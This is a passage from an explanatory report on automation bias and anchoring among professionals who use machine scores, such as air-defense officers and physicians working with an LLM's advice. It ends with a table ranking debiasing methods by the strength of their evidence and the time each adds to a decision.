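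Officers also need to know how often a "hostile" label is correct, rather than how often the software is right overall. As with Patriot's missile labels in Iraq, software that rarely mislabels a friendly aircraft can still be wrong about most of the threats it reports if real threats are rare. Replacing the score with a range would show its uncertainty but might not weaken the anchor. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments in which ranges had about as much influence as single numbers.

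Other researchers have added prompts or explanations to a machine's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Some of the physicians also received a two-part nudge meant to make them examine the advice more carefully. A nudge that made physicians distrust all the advice could look like a success when half of it is wrong, so the cases with correct advice matter just as much. Explanations may work differently for experts than for laypeople. Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in AI diagnosis of skin conditions, and the title of their 2026 article refers to "divergent impacts" on clinicians and laypeople, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.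 Experiments with online volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to designing a display for officers.

### Which methods have the best evidence, and which are fast enough

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence from professionals, strongest first. Methods ranked higher have been better tested but do not necessarily work better.

| Method | Professionals tested | Result | Extra time during the decision |
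|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an estimate first | 59 auditors, 19 veterinary radiologists | Auditors found more errors; radiologists agreed less with the AI, right or wrong | Seconds, for a simple judgment |
| Withholding the score | 227 radiologists, 28 pathologists | No average loss for radiologists; pathologists were less accurate without the AI | None |
| Considering the opposite | 60 car mechanics and dealers | Anchoring fell by two-thirds | Long enough to think of a few reasons |
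| Writing reasons | Auditors, 145 judges | Less influence from management's label and from an irrelevant fact | About two minutes for the judges |
| Showing the machine's accuracy | 157 general practitioners, 236 cadets | Mixed | Very little |
| Training | None for anchoring | Less anchoring among volunteers for 12 weeks | None |
| Warnings | None | Little or no benefit among students and other volunteers | Very little |

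Considering the opposite has the most direct evidence of reducing anchoring itself, but that evidence comes from one experiment with 15 people in each group. I rank it below the method of recording an estimate first because the experiment with auditors also measured whether people found the error.

An air-defense crew with a minute to decide doesn't have time to write out reasons, and may not have time to think of good arguments against a score either. Crews could prepare some arguments in advance, such as a short list of ways an airliner can look like an attacker, but no one appears to have tested whether this reduces anchoring.

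Recording an estimate first can be quick enough if the answer is simple. The West Point cadets recorded theirs in 10 seconds or less. In 10 seconds, though, an aircraft at 500 knots covers about 1.4 nautical miles, and a missile covers more. A ship could avoid most of this delay by having one officer judge the track without the score while another sees the score immediately.
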